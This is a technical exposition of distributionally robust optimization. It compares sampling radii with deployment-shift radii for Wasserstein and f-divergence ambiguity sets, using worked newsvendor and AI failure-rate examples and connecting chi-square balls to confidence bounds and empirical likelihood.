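# Ambiguity Radii for Sampling Error and for Deployment Shift

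## What a distributionally robust certificate says

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. The analyst considers a set of probability distributions, rather than a single estimate, and looks for the decision whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. The method grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory, and machine learning researchers now use it to train and assess models. Its users also offer the worst expected loss over the set as an upper bound on the loss they will actually incur. Whether that bound is justified depends on which distributions the set contains.

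Histories of the field usually begin with Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper on the newsvendor problem, in which a newsvendor must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Scarf looked for the order with the best worst-case expected profit over all demand distributions with a given mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to that paper and the name to later work by Delage and Ye.

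A loss is a number that measures how badly a decision turns out in one case. It could be the number of copies a newsvendor runs short, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average loss over all possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. If ℓ(x, z) is the loss of decision x in case z, then E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] is the expected loss of x under the distribution Q. When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the failure rate.

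Three distributions matter here. The training distribution, P_S, is the unknown distribution that produced the data, whether the analyst uses those data to fit a model or to evaluate one. The standard theory treats the data as n independent draws from P_S. The empirical distribution, P_n, is the only one of the three that the analyst can see. It gives each observed case weight 1/n, so the expected loss under P_n is the average loss on the data. The deployment distribution, P_T, is the distribution of the cases the system meets in use.

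The simplest course is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the decision with the lowest average loss on the data. It can disappoint even if nothing changes between training and use, because a decision that looks best on one sample owes part of its showing to the accidents of that sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, call this the optimizer's curse and compare it to what statisticians know as overfitting. It can also disappoint because P_T differs from P_S. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, draw the whole process as a chain, in which sampling separates the training distribution from the empirical one and a further shift separates training from test. They count statistical error and distribution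 shift as separate causes of poor performance. (Their chain starts with one more step, corruption of the training data, which is the business of the neighbouring field of robust statistics.)

DRO puts an ambiguity set in place of the single distribution P_n. This is the set of distributions over which the analyst takes the worst case, and the problem becomes

min over x of [ max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] ].

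The choice of set determines how cautious the answer is. Rahimian and Mehrotra point out two extremes. If the set contains only the true distribution, DRO reduces to ordinary optimization of the expected loss. If it contains every distribution on the possible cases, one of them puts all the probability on the worst case, so the bound on the failure rate is 100% for any model that fails on at least one case.

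Most recent work defines the ambiguity set as a ball containing all distributions within a chosen distance, the radius, of a central distribution, usually P_n. Scarf's kind of set is defined by a mean and a variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so such a set keeps implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. With a ball, the analyst can adjust the set's size, and at radius zero the set contains only the central distribution.

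The certificate is the worst-case expected loss over the ball. The term comes from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who define its reliability as the probability, over repeated draws of the data, that the true expected loss is no higher than the certificate. More generally, the coverage of a set or a bound is the probability, over repeated draws of the data, that it contains what it is meant to contain.

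### Two ways to measure distance

A radius has meaning only relative to a chosen measure of distance between distributions. Most of the literature uses one of two families of measures, and a change that is small under one family can be large under the other.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. The distance between two cases can be defined, for example, as the difference between two demands. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that the distributions give each case and ignores the distance between cases. If the central distribution gives case i probability p_i and the other gives it q_i, the divergence is the sum over i of p_i f(q_i/p_i), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence,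 which simplifies to the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i).

Suppose a newsvendor's records show demand of 10 copies on half of the days and 20 on the other half. Next season, the busy days make up 60% of days. Turning the old distribution into the new one requires moving a tenth of the probability mass from 10 to 20, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 copy. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.8 for quiet days and 1.2 for busy ones. The chi-square divergence is 0.5 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.4 × log 0.8 + 0.6 × log 1.2, or about 0.020.

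Now suppose the mix of days stays the same but demand rises by one copy every day, to 11 or 21. All the mass moves by one copy, so the Wasserstein distance is again 1. The chi-square divergence is infinite because the new distribution puts probability on values that had none before, so the ratio has a zero in its denominator.

In general, a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball around the data can only reweight the observed cases, while a Wasserstein ball can also move probability to unobserved values. A few f-divergences, such as total variation, stay finite when probability moves to new values, but Kuhn and colleagues note that the DRO literature often restricts those balls to the observed points as well. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) treats this restriction as a defect because it excludes many relevant distributions. Reweighting does suit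 some problems. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the worst case over such a ball as an adversary giving more weight to samples with high loss, which can expose poor performance on a minority of the population.

The two balls also give different certificates. Suppose the newsvendor orders 15 copies and the loss is the number of copies short. The average shortfall in the records is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 copies. Within a chi-square radius of 0.04, busy days can make up at most 60% of the total, so the certificate is 0.6 × 5 = 3 copies. Within a Wasserstein radius of 1, the worst distribution keeps demand on quiet days unchanged and moves the busy half of the mass from 20 to 22, which uses the full radius. The certificate is then 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 copies. No distribution in this ball has a larger average shortfall, because moving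 demand by one copy adds at most one copy to the shortfall.

That last step needs a loss that does not grow too fast. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example where it fails. All of the data lie at zero, the loss is the square of the outcome, and the outcome can be any real number. Moving a mass r/ρ from zero to a point ρ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance exactly r from the data, with expected loss rρ. This loss grows without bound as ρ increases, so the certificate is infinite for every positive radius r.

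### The deduction behind every certificate

For any distribution Q and any decision x,

if Q lies in the ball, then E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] ≤ the worst expected loss of x over the ball.

This is true by the definition of a worst case and requires no statistics or any property of the data. It holds for every decision, including one chosen by looking at the data, which is the source of the optimizer's curse. The two-line proof in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) is that the unknown distribution is in the ball with the stated probability, and whenever it is, the inequality follows. Guo adds that the ball need not be centred at P_n. The centre could also be a forecast from a predictive model, provided the ball contains the unknown distribution with the required probability.

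The only difficulty is therefore establishing that Q lies in the ball. If Q lies outside it, the bound may or may not hold. The newsvendor's chi-square certificate was 3 copies. If the two demand values rise to 11 and 21, the distribution is outside the ball, but the expected shortfall is 0.5 × 6 = 3 copies, so the bound happens to hold. If they rise to 12 and 22, the expected shortfall is 3.5 copies and the bound fails.

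### Two claims of membership

A certificate can rest on the claim that P_S is in the ball or that P_T is. The optimization problem and the resulting number look the same in both cases. Published descriptions of DRO use both readings. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn design their ball to contain the distributions that could have generated the training sample, which is a claim about P_S. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists DRO among techniques for discrepancies between the training and deployment distributions, so the relevant distribution there is P_T.

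The claim about P_S, the distribution that produced the sample, rests on how the data were collected. The n cases must be independent draws from P_S, and often extreme cases must also be rare enough. Probability theory then limits how far P_n is likely to be from P_S, so an analyst can use the sample size to compute a radius around P_n that includes P_S with, say, 95% probability. This is a sampling radius, and it can be justified without knowing anything about the future.

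Some balls, though, cannot contain P_S when it is continuous, as for a quantity that can take any value in a range. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any finite set of points, while a Kullback-Leibler ball around P_n contains only distributions on the observed points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that such a ball contains P_S with probability zero. A certificate from an f-divergence ball then needs an argument that doesn't rely on the ball containing P_S, even if the certificate is only for the training distribution. Wasserstein balls avoid this problem because they contain both discrete and continuous distributions.

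A shift radius is a radius meant to bring P_T inside the ball. The data come from P_S, so even a large number of independent draws cannot show how far P_T lies from P_S without a premise that links the two. Evidence about that distance has to come from outside the sample, for instance from cases collected in deployment or from knowledge of what can change and by how much. Without such evidence, the analyst sets the radius by assumption.

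Blanchet and colleagues also distinguish sampling error from deployment shift. They write that it is natural to shrink the radius as the sample grows when guarding against overfitting, because P_n converges to P_S. They call the choice of radius for an unknown shift "not purely a statistical problem", since it also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, stating that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible with no information beyond the training sample. Their comparison of methods therefore assumes that the analyst knows something about the shift, such as its size or direction.

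### A running example

Suppose a company tests an AI model on n = 10,000 requests drawn independently from the training distribution, and the model fails on 200 of them, or 2%. The model is already fixed, so there is no decision to optimize, and a certificate is the highest failure rate over all distributions in the ball.

Hard requests make up 5% of the test, and the model fails on 21% of them (105 of 500). Easy requests make up the other 95%, and the model fails on 1% of them (95 of 9,500).

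After release, users bring harder work, and the share of hard requests rises to 15%. The model itself does not change, and it fails on each kind of request exactly as often as before. Its overall failure rate is now

0.15 × 21% + 0.85 × 1% = 3.15% + 0.85% = 4%.

The failure rate has doubled, although the test was sound and the model is no worse at any kind of request. The shift triples the weight of the hard requests, cuts the weight of the easy ones by about a tenth, and introduces no new kind of request. An f-divergence ball around the test data can therefore contain the new mix if its radius is large enough. It could not do so if users began to send kinds of requests that were absent from the test.

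If the true failure rate under P_S is close to the 2% measured in the test, a 3% certificate would be correct for the training distribution but wrong for the deployment distribution.

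## Radii from concentration inequalities

A concentration inequality bounds the probability that a quantity computed from a random sample lands far from its true value. Applying one to the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution P_n and the training distribution P_S yields a sampling radius for a given sample size and confidence level. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived the standard guarantee this way, using an inequality that Fournier and Guillin (2013) proved in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*.

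### From a sample size to a radius

The guarantee holds only if extreme cases are rare. Each case z is a list of d numbers, and ‖z‖ is its size. The light-tail condition requires that, for some exponent a > 1, the expected value of exp(‖z‖^a) under P_S is finite. Any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits meets it, and so does a normally distributed one. A quantity fails it for every a if the probability that its size exceeds t falls only as a negative power of t. The condition concerns P_S itself, so no finite sample can confirm it.

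Write W for the Wasserstein distance. Under the light-tail condition, n independent draws from P_S satisfy, for every n and every r up to 1,

Pr[ W(P_S, P_n) ≥ r ] ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n r^max(d,2)).

The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d, a and the expected value in the light-tail condition. For r above 1, the exponent a replaces max(d,2), and for d = 2 the inequality has an extra logarithmic factor.

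The right-hand side is the largest possible probability that P_S lies outside the ball. Setting it equal to a tolerated failure probability β, such as 5%, and solving for r gives

r = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n) )^(1/max(d,2)).

This formula applies when n is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, the value at which r falls to 1. For fixed constants, the radius is of order (log(1/β)/n)^(1/max(d,2)).

With this radius, the ball contains P_S with probability at least 1 − β. The certificate of the decision that DRO selects then holds for P_S with at least the same probability, by the deduction in the previous section.

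The derivation uses independence only when it applies the Fournier-Guillin inequality. If a newsvendor's records come from consecutive days and busy days cluster together, 1,000 records can carry less information than 1,000 independent draws, and the formula may give too small a radius. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to Markov chains and some other dependent sequences, but they leave the matching concentration inequalities to later work.

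The probability 1 − β is taken over the draw of the training sample. If 1,000 companies each drew their own sample from the same P_S and built a 95% ball from it, on average at least 950 of the balls would contain P_S. The 95% does not measure how likely next year's cases are to resemble this year's, because the calculation includes no random variable for next year's conditions.

Under this formula, raising the confidence level increases the radius only modestly. Going from β = 5% to β = 0.1% raises log(1/β) from 3.0 to 6.9. Ignoring c₁, the radius grows by about 52% when d = 1 and by only 9% when d = 10. This modest growth depends on light tails. Fournier and Guillin also prove a version that requires only a finite moment of order above 2, but part of its failure probability shrinks as a power of r instead of exponentially, so each further cut in β requires a larger increase in the radius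 than it would with light tails.

### The dimension problem

Adding data is far less effective at shrinking the radius. For d > 2, the radius falls as n^(−1/d), so halving it requires 2^d times as much data. The table shows only the effect of the dimension and omits the constants and the confidence level.

| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the radius | n^(−1/max(d,2)) at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
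| 1 | 4 times as much | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 times | 0.046 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.40 |
| 100 | about 10^30 times | 0.91 |

A sharper proof could not remove the problem in general. Fournier and Guillin show this with a uniform distribution on a cube. In ten dimensions, cutting every side of a cube with side 1 in half makes 1,024 cells with side 1/2. If 1,024 data points fall at random in the cube, about 37% of the cells will be empty. Part of the probability in each empty cell lies well inside its walls, so it must move a distance proportional to the cell's side to reach any data point. Halving the side of the cells again makes 4^10 of them, or about a million, and filling these equally well takes 1,024 times as many points.

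Some distributions are easier to estimate from samples. Another of their examples covers the newsvendor whose demand is 10 or 20 copies with equal probability. If demand was 20 copies on a fraction f of the recorded days, the Wasserstein distance between P_n and P_S is 10 × |f − 0.5| copies. This distance averages about 0.4 copies after 100 days and 0.04 after 10,000, so it shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2). The rate would be the same if the two possible outcomes were points in a thousand-dimensional space.

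The radius depends on how much of the space the data fill. *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (Dedecker, Fischer and Michel, 2026) extends the Fournier-Guillin inequalities by replacing the dimension of the surrounding space with the covering dimension of the distribution's support. The support is, roughly, the region where cases can occur, and its covering dimension describes how fast the number of small balls needed to cover it grows as the balls shrink. For example, data with ten coordinates that all lie on one smooth curve have covering dimension 1. This extension can make the radius small enough to be useful in a high-dimensional problem, but the analyst has to know or assume that the support has a low covering dimension.

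Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their formula in practice, even in low dimensions, and recommend tuning the radius on the data instead. An analyst can work out c₁ and c₂ from the Fournier-Guillin proof, but the resulting ball is larger than necessary, so P_S falls outside it with probability well below β. The formula also does not depend on the observed values, so it gives the same radius for a tightly clustered sample as for a scattered one of the same size.

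### The certificate as average loss plus a slope penalty

For many losses the worst case over a Wasserstein ball has a simple form. Suppose that the loss of a decision changes by at most L times the distance between any two cases. The smallest such L is the steepest slope of the loss, or its Lipschitz constant. Take any distribution Q within distance r of P_n. Some way of moving mass turns P_n into Q with an average distance of at most r. Mass that moves a distance s changes its loss by at most L × s, so the average loss rises by at most L × r. Therefore

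worst expected loss ≤ average loss on the data + r × L.

The two sides are equal if the loss keeps rising at its steepest slope arbitrarily far from the data and the ball is allowed to include distributions that reach that far. An adversary can then move a mass of r/D a large distance D from a data point, which uses the whole radius and raises the average loss by nearly r × L. Gao (2020) states these conditions in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove equality for convex losses when a case can be any point in the space.

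When the newsvendor orders 15 copies, the loss is the number of copies short, which rises with slope 1 once demand exceeds 15. The average shortfall was 2.5 copies, so at radius 1 the formula gives a certificate of 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 3.5 copies, matching the direct calculation in the previous section.

Now suppose that demand can never exceed 21 copies. The adversary can move the busy half of the mass only from 20 to 21, which uses half of the radius and adds 0.5 copies to the average shortfall. It does best to spend the rest of the radius moving quiet days from 10 to 21. Each of these days moves 11 copies but adds only 6 copies of shortfall, so the average rises by 0.5 × 6/11, or about 0.27. The certificate is 3.27 copies, and the formula's 3.5 is only an upper bound.

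A similar gap appears when unsold copies cost more than missed sales. The loss is then steepest where demand falls short of the order, but the adversary can lower demand only to zero. Gao handles a newsvendor problem of this type by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger unit cost to the smaller one.

Under this formula, minimizing the worst-case loss means minimizing the average loss plus r times the steepest slope, so a larger radius favours decisions whose loss varies less from case to case. In a linear prediction model where only the input features can move, the steepest slope is proportional to the size of the coefficient vector, so DRO amounts to fitting the model with a penalty on large coefficients, a standard remedy for overfitting.

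In the newsvendor problem, the steepest slope is the larger of the two unit costs whatever the order size, so if demand can take any value, the penalty adds the same constant to every option. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that DRO and ERM then choose the same order at every radius. A larger radius therefore raises the certificate without giving the newsvendor more protection.

This depends on measuring distance as an average. The order-2 Wasserstein distance, the square root of the average squared distance, gives more weight to long moves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) derives the robust solution for Wasserstein distances of every order from 1 upwards. The result covers the newsvendor because the best order quantity is a quantile of demand. If a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold copy, the formula for the order-2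 distance raises the order quantity by 0.75 copies for each copy of radius. For the order-1 distance, the quantity does not change, which agrees with the slope argument.

A failure rate needs separate treatment because its loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite slope in a continuous space. Consider the AI model that failed on 2% of 10,000 test requests. Suppose the company describes each request by ten numbers and measures distance between these descriptions, and that every request the model handled correctly is at least 1 away from any request on which it would fail. An adversary with radius r can then turn at most a fraction r of the requests into failures, so the certificate is at most 2% + r.

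Ignoring constants, n^(−1/10) is about 0.40 for 10,000 requests, so this bound is 42%. Lowering it to 3% would require a radius of 0.01, and therefore n = 10^20. Yet the observed failure rate is already quite precise, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, regardless of how many numbers describe a request. The ball is so large because its radius accounts for error in estimating the whole distribution of requests, while the company wants to know only one average.

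### Covering the loss or the best decision

A ball that contains P_S is sufficient for a valid certificate, but not necessary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes this and adds that the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster than the dimension problem suggests. Three lines of work have found such radii by replacing containment with a weaker requirement on the ball.

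The simplest case is a loss fixed before the analyst sees the data. Gao shows that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

expected loss under P_S ≤ average loss on the data + L × √(τt/n).

τ measures how spread out P_S is. It is finite whenever exp(b‖z‖²) has a finite expected value for some b > 0, and if no two cases are more than D apart, we can take τ = 2D². By the slope formula, the right-hand side is the certificate for a ball of radius √(τt/n) if the conditions for equality hold. One of these conditions is that the ball must be allowed to include distributions that extend outside the region where the data can fall. With D = 1, t = 3 (for 95% confidence) and n = 10,000, the radius is 0.024 in any dimension, and halving it takes only four times the data.

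A trained model is harder to certify because training uses the data to pick the loss, so the bound must hold for all candidate models at once. For a finite number M of candidates, the chances of failure add up to at most M × e^(−t), and replacing t by t + log M brings this total down to e^(−t). For a model with continuous parameters, Gao lays a fine grid over the possible values, applies the same argument to the grid points, and bounds the error from the gaps between them. This error is of order 1/n and must be added to the certificate.

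For a smooth loss with ten parameters that range over a set of diameter 1, Gao's formula gives a radius of about 0.14 in the same example. This is six times the radius for a fixed loss, but it still shrinks as n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of parameters, d, enters this radius as a factor of √d, whereas the Fournier-Guillin radius has the dimension of the data in its exponent.

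Linear models allow even smaller radii. According to Gao, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) obtained radii of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, for linear regression, linear classification and their kernel versions, at any finite sample size. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of features. Gao obtains a radius for linear prediction that does not depend on this number, provided that distances are Euclidean and the features have light enough tails.

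Linear models are easier because the features affect the loss only through a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues use a 2025 result by Mao and others to make this exact. For fixed coefficients, the worst case over a ball in the full space equals the worst case over a ball of distributions of the prediction error, with the radius scaled by the size of the coefficient vector. The analyst therefore only has to cover the distribution of the prediction error, which is one-dimensional.

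Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019), again in Gao's account, choose the smallest radius at which, with high probability, the ball contains at least one distribution, not necessarily P_S, that shares an optimal decision with P_S. Suppose the task is to estimate a vector of d quantities under squared error, so that the best estimate under any distribution is its mean. The ball then only needs to contain a distribution with the same mean as P_S. Shifting every data point to correct the error in the sample mean produces one, and its distance from P_n is the size of that error. With ten quantities, each with standard deviation 1, and n = 10,000, the error is typically about √(10/10,000), or 0.03.

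This gives a confidence region for the best decision, with a radius that shrinks as n^(−1/2). It does not by itself bound the expected loss of the decision the analyst makes. In the squared-error example, the order-1 certificate is infinite at every positive radius, even though the ball shows where the true mean is likely to be. Gao also objects that the result is asymptotic. It holds as n grows with the dimension fixed, but robust methods are most useful when n is small.

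Zhang and colleagues assume only that certain moments are finite, where earlier results needed exponentially light tails. Their finite-sample guarantees for quantile regression are of order n^(−1/2) and avoid the dimension problem. For a newsvendor with occasional very large orders, the weaker tail condition may determine whether any guarantee applies.

Simulations also support the faster rate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used several methods, including cross-validation, to tune the radius for portfolios of ten assets, and the radii shrank at roughly n^(−1/2). At that rate, 100 times the data cuts the radius by a factor of 10, compared with 1.6 at the n^(−1/10) rate from the concentration formula.

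These smaller radii support certificates only for the class of losses they were derived for, whereas a ball that contains P_S supports a certificate for every loss at once, including one the analyst thinks of later. If the company changes its model family or its definition of failure, it has to derive the smaller radius again. Both kinds of radius still require the data to come from P_S.

### Containing the distribution and bounding the loss

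Guo defines a separate radius for each aim. The distributional radius is the smallest at which the ball contains P_S with probability 1 − β, and the certificate radius is the smallest at which the certificate holds with that same probability. At any radius, the certificate is at least as likely to hold as the ball is to contain P_S, so the certificate radius cannot be larger than the distributional radius. How much smaller it can be depends on the loss and the available decisions, and cannot be determined from this argument.

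Guo tested several ways of choosing the ball on 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems. Demand came from five families of distributions, each sample had between 20 and 500 observations, and a missed sale cost four times as much as an unsold copy. One method centred the ball at P_n and estimated the radius by bootstrapping (resampling the data). The others centred it at a fitted model of demand. Each method was meant to produce a ball that contained the true demand distribution in 95% of problems. Regret is the expected cost of an order minus the expected cost of the best possible order.

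| Centre and radius | Balls containing the demand distribution | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0.68 |
| Fitted model, learned radius | 95.6% | 9.98 | 1.22 |
| Fitted model, learned radius with conformal correction | 95.5% | 9.96 | 1.22 |
| Fitted model, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 1.22 |

The learned radius is the prediction of a regression model trained on other simulated problems. The conformal correction adjusts that prediction using the model's errors on a separate set of problems. The corrected radius meets the target on average if the new problem is exchangeable with those in the separate set. Both methods need problems whose true distribution is known. Simulation provides them, but a company with one data set usually has none.

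The method that missed the coverage target had the lowest regret. The three methods with the fitted model had identical regret, although one used a radius more than two and a half times as large as the others. This follows from the slope formula, because the radius cannot change a newsvendor's order when demand is unrestricted. The difference in regret between the first row and the rest comes from the centre of the ball. The 95.5% is an average over very different problems, and coverage with the conformal correction ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand family and sample size.

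These percentages measure how often the ball contained the true distribution, not how often the certificate held, and the two rates can differ widely. In the main setting of Guo's simulated portfolio problems, with five assets and 25 observations, the bootstrap ball had a mean radius of 0.029 and contained the true distribution in none of 4,000 problems, but its certificate held in all of them. The conformal ball had a mean radius of 0.138, nearly five times as large, and contained the distribution in 95.3% of problems. Its certificate also always held.

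The containment figures for portfolios depend on a numerical approximation of the Wasserstein distance. The approximation was off by 25% on average in the ten cases where Guo could compare it with an exact calculation. An error of that size affects the 95.3% figure more than it affects the difference from the bootstrap radius.

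## Small f-divergence radii as confidence bounds

In Guo's portfolio problems, the bootstrap ball never contained the true distribution, yet its certificate always held. For f-divergence balls, a precise theory explains how a ball can bound the loss without containing the distribution. If the radius of a chi-square ball shrinks in proportion to 1/n, its certificate equals the average loss on the data plus a multiple of the standard error. The analyst can then set the radius by the same rule as an ordinary confidence bound, even if the ball has no chance of containing P_S.

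### The worst mean over a chi-square ball

Fix a decision, and let z₁, …, z_n be its losses on the data. Write z̄ for their average and s² for their variance, (1/n) Σ (z_i − z̄)². A distribution in the ball gives data point i a weight p_i, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Let the radius be ρ/n, where ρ does not depend on n. The ratio of new to old probability at point i is np_i, so the chi-square divergence is (1/n) Σ (np_i − 1)², and a distribution belongs to the ball if

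Σ (np_i − 1)² ≤ ρ.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, find the worst mean in a few lines. (They put a factor of ½ in the divergence, so their formulas have 2ρ where these have ρ.) Let u_i = p_i − 1/n be the change in the weight of point i. These changes sum to zero, so subtracting z̄ from every loss makes no difference to Σ u_i z_i, and the new mean is

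Σ p_i z_i = z̄ + Σ u_i (z_i − z̄).

In terms of the changes, the condition for membership is Σ u_i² ≤ ρ/n². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Since Σ (z_i − z̄)² = ns²,

Σ u_i (z_i − z̄) ≤ √(ρ/n²) × √(ns²) = √(ρs²/n).

No distribution in the ball can therefore have a mean above z̄ + √(ρs²/n). The two sides of the inequality are equal when each change is proportional to the deviation z_i − z̄ and the changes use the whole radius. The weights are then

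p_i = (1/n) × [1 + √(ρ/n) × (z_i − z̄)/s].

These weights sum to 1, and they form a distribution as long as none is negative. The smallest weight falls on the smallest loss, so the condition is √(ρ/n) × (z̄ − smallest loss)/s ≤ 1. When it holds, the worst mean is exactly

z̄ + √(ρs²/n), or the sample mean plus √ρ standard errors.

A very small sample can violate the condition. Suppose a model fails on 9 of 10 requests and ρ = 4. The formula gives a worst failure rate of 109%, because it assigns a negative weight to the one success. The true worst case gives that success no weight, so the failure rate is 100%. The formula is still an upper bound on the worst mean. Duchi and Namkoong show that it overshoots by at most Mρ/n if the losses span a range M. They also show that the probability that the formula is inexact shrinks exponentially with n once n is large enough relative to M²/σ², where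 σ² is the variance of the loss under P_S.

### The dual formula and other divergences

The worst mean has a second expression that still holds when some weights reach zero, and it covers other divergences too. Attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the limit on the divergence and a price η to the requirement that the weights sum to 1. At given prices, each data point poses a separate problem in one variable, which is to choose the ratio t = np_i that maximizes t(z_i − η) − λf(t). The maximum is λf*((z_i − η)/λ), where f*(y) is the largest value of yt − f(t) over t ≥ 0. Choosing the prices that make the total as low as possible gives

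worst mean = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { (1/n) Σ λf*((z_i − η)/λ) + λρ/n + η }.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, credit this formula to Ben-Tal and colleagues. It replaces a search over n weights with a search over two dual variables. If the loss is convex in the decision, minimizing over the decision and both dual variables together is a single convex problem. Any pair of values for the dual variables gives an upper bound on the worst mean, so stopping the search early can only make the bound too high.

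For the chi-square divergence, f*(y) = y + y²/4 when y ≥ −2, and f*(y) = −1 below that, where the weight is zero. If every weight is positive at the optimum, the expression in braces simplifies to

z̄ + [s² + (z̄ − η)²]/(4λ) + λρ/n.

The optimal Lagrange multipliers are η = z̄ and λ = (s/2)√(n/ρ). The last two terms then each equal half of √(ρs²/n), and the total agrees with the Cauchy-Schwarz result.

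With other divergences the formula holds approximately. Duchi and colleagues require f to be three times differentiable near 1, with f(1) = f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 2. The last of these conditions only fixes the scale. If the losses have finite variance, then

worst mean = z̄ + √(ρs²/n) + ε_n/√n,

where ε_n tends to zero with probability 1. As the radius shrinks, the ratios np_i crowd around 1, where every such f is close to (t − 1)². Kuhn and colleagues describe the same Taylor approximation for smooth divergences in general. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has f″(1) = 1, half the required value, so a Kullback-Leibler ball needs a radius of ρ/(2n) to match a chi-square ball of radius ρ/n.

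The approximation also holds for all decisions at once if the set of decisions is closed and bounded and the loss changes smoothly enough from one decision to the next. Minimizing the certificate is then nearly the same as minimizing the average loss plus √ρ standard errors. This penalty depends only on how much the observed losses vary, whereas the penalty for the Wasserstein balls of the previous section was the steepest slope of the loss, which depends on cases that may never occur.

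### Choosing ρ for a stated confidence

By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent losses is approximately normal around the expected loss under P_S, and s/√n estimates its standard error. As n grows, the probability that the certificate is at least the expected loss therefore approaches the probability that a standard normal variable is at most √ρ. For 95% confidence, √ρ = 1.645 and ρ = 2.706.

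The lowest mean over the ball is about √ρ standard errors below z̄, so the ball also gives a two-sided interval. The probability that this interval contains the expected loss approaches Pr[N² ≤ ρ], where N is a standard normal variable. N² has the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so ρ is a quantile of that distribution. A 95% interval requires the 95% quantile, 3.841. A 95% upper bound requires only the 90% quantile, 2.706, because in half of the remaining 10% of cases the expected loss is below the interval and the upper bound still holds. The chi-square distribution comes from the central limit theorem, so the same quantiles apply to the Kullback-Leibler divergence and every other divergence on the common scale.

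In the running example, the observed failure rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. With ρ = 2.706, the certificate is

2% + 1.645 × 0.14% = 2.23%.

This is the ordinary one-sided 95% confidence bound for a failure rate. The worst distribution gives each of the 200 failures 11.5% more weight and each of the 9,800 successes about 0.24% less. The radius is 2.706/10,000, or 0.00027. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius ρ/(2n) gives a certificate of 2.235%, almost the same as the 2.230% here. For the same data, the Wasserstein radius designed to contain the whole distribution of requests gave a certificate of 42%.

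The argument so far assumes a decision fixed in advance. When the data also select the decision, Duchi and colleagues prove that the lowest certificate over all decisions is an upper bound on the lowest expected loss achievable under P_S, with probability approaching 95% if the best decision is unique. In smooth problems, the selected decision's expected loss is only about 1/n higher than the best decision's. This difference is negligible next to a margin of order 1/√n, so in large samples the bound also holds for the selected decision.

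Ties between decisions reduce the coverage. Suppose two decisions are equally good and their losses are independent. The lower certificate is high enough only if both are, which has probability 0.95², or about 90%. Duchi and colleagues give a general expression for the coverage in terms of a random process over the set of best decisions, but note that it is hard to evaluate.

### Empirical likelihood

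The same intervals appeared in statistics in the 1980s as part of Art Owen's empirical likelihood. Owen treats any set of weights w₁, …, w_n on the data as a candidate distribution and defines its likelihood as the product of the weights. Equal weights of 1/n maximize the likelihood. Dividing the likelihood of any other weights by this maximum gives the product of the terms nw_i.

A test of whether the expected loss could be μ uses the highest relative likelihood, R(μ), among all weights that give a mean loss of μ. If μ is far from the sample mean, the weights must be very uneven and R(μ) is small. Owen proved in 1988 that, for independent draws with a finite positive variance, the distribution of −2 log R(μ) at the true mean approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The values of μ for which −2 log R(μ) is at most 3.841 therefore form an approximate 95% confidence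 interval.

The connection to DRO is that −2 log R(μ) ≤ ρ holds exactly when some set of weights has mean μ and satisfies

−(2/n) Σ log(nw_i) ≤ ρ/n.

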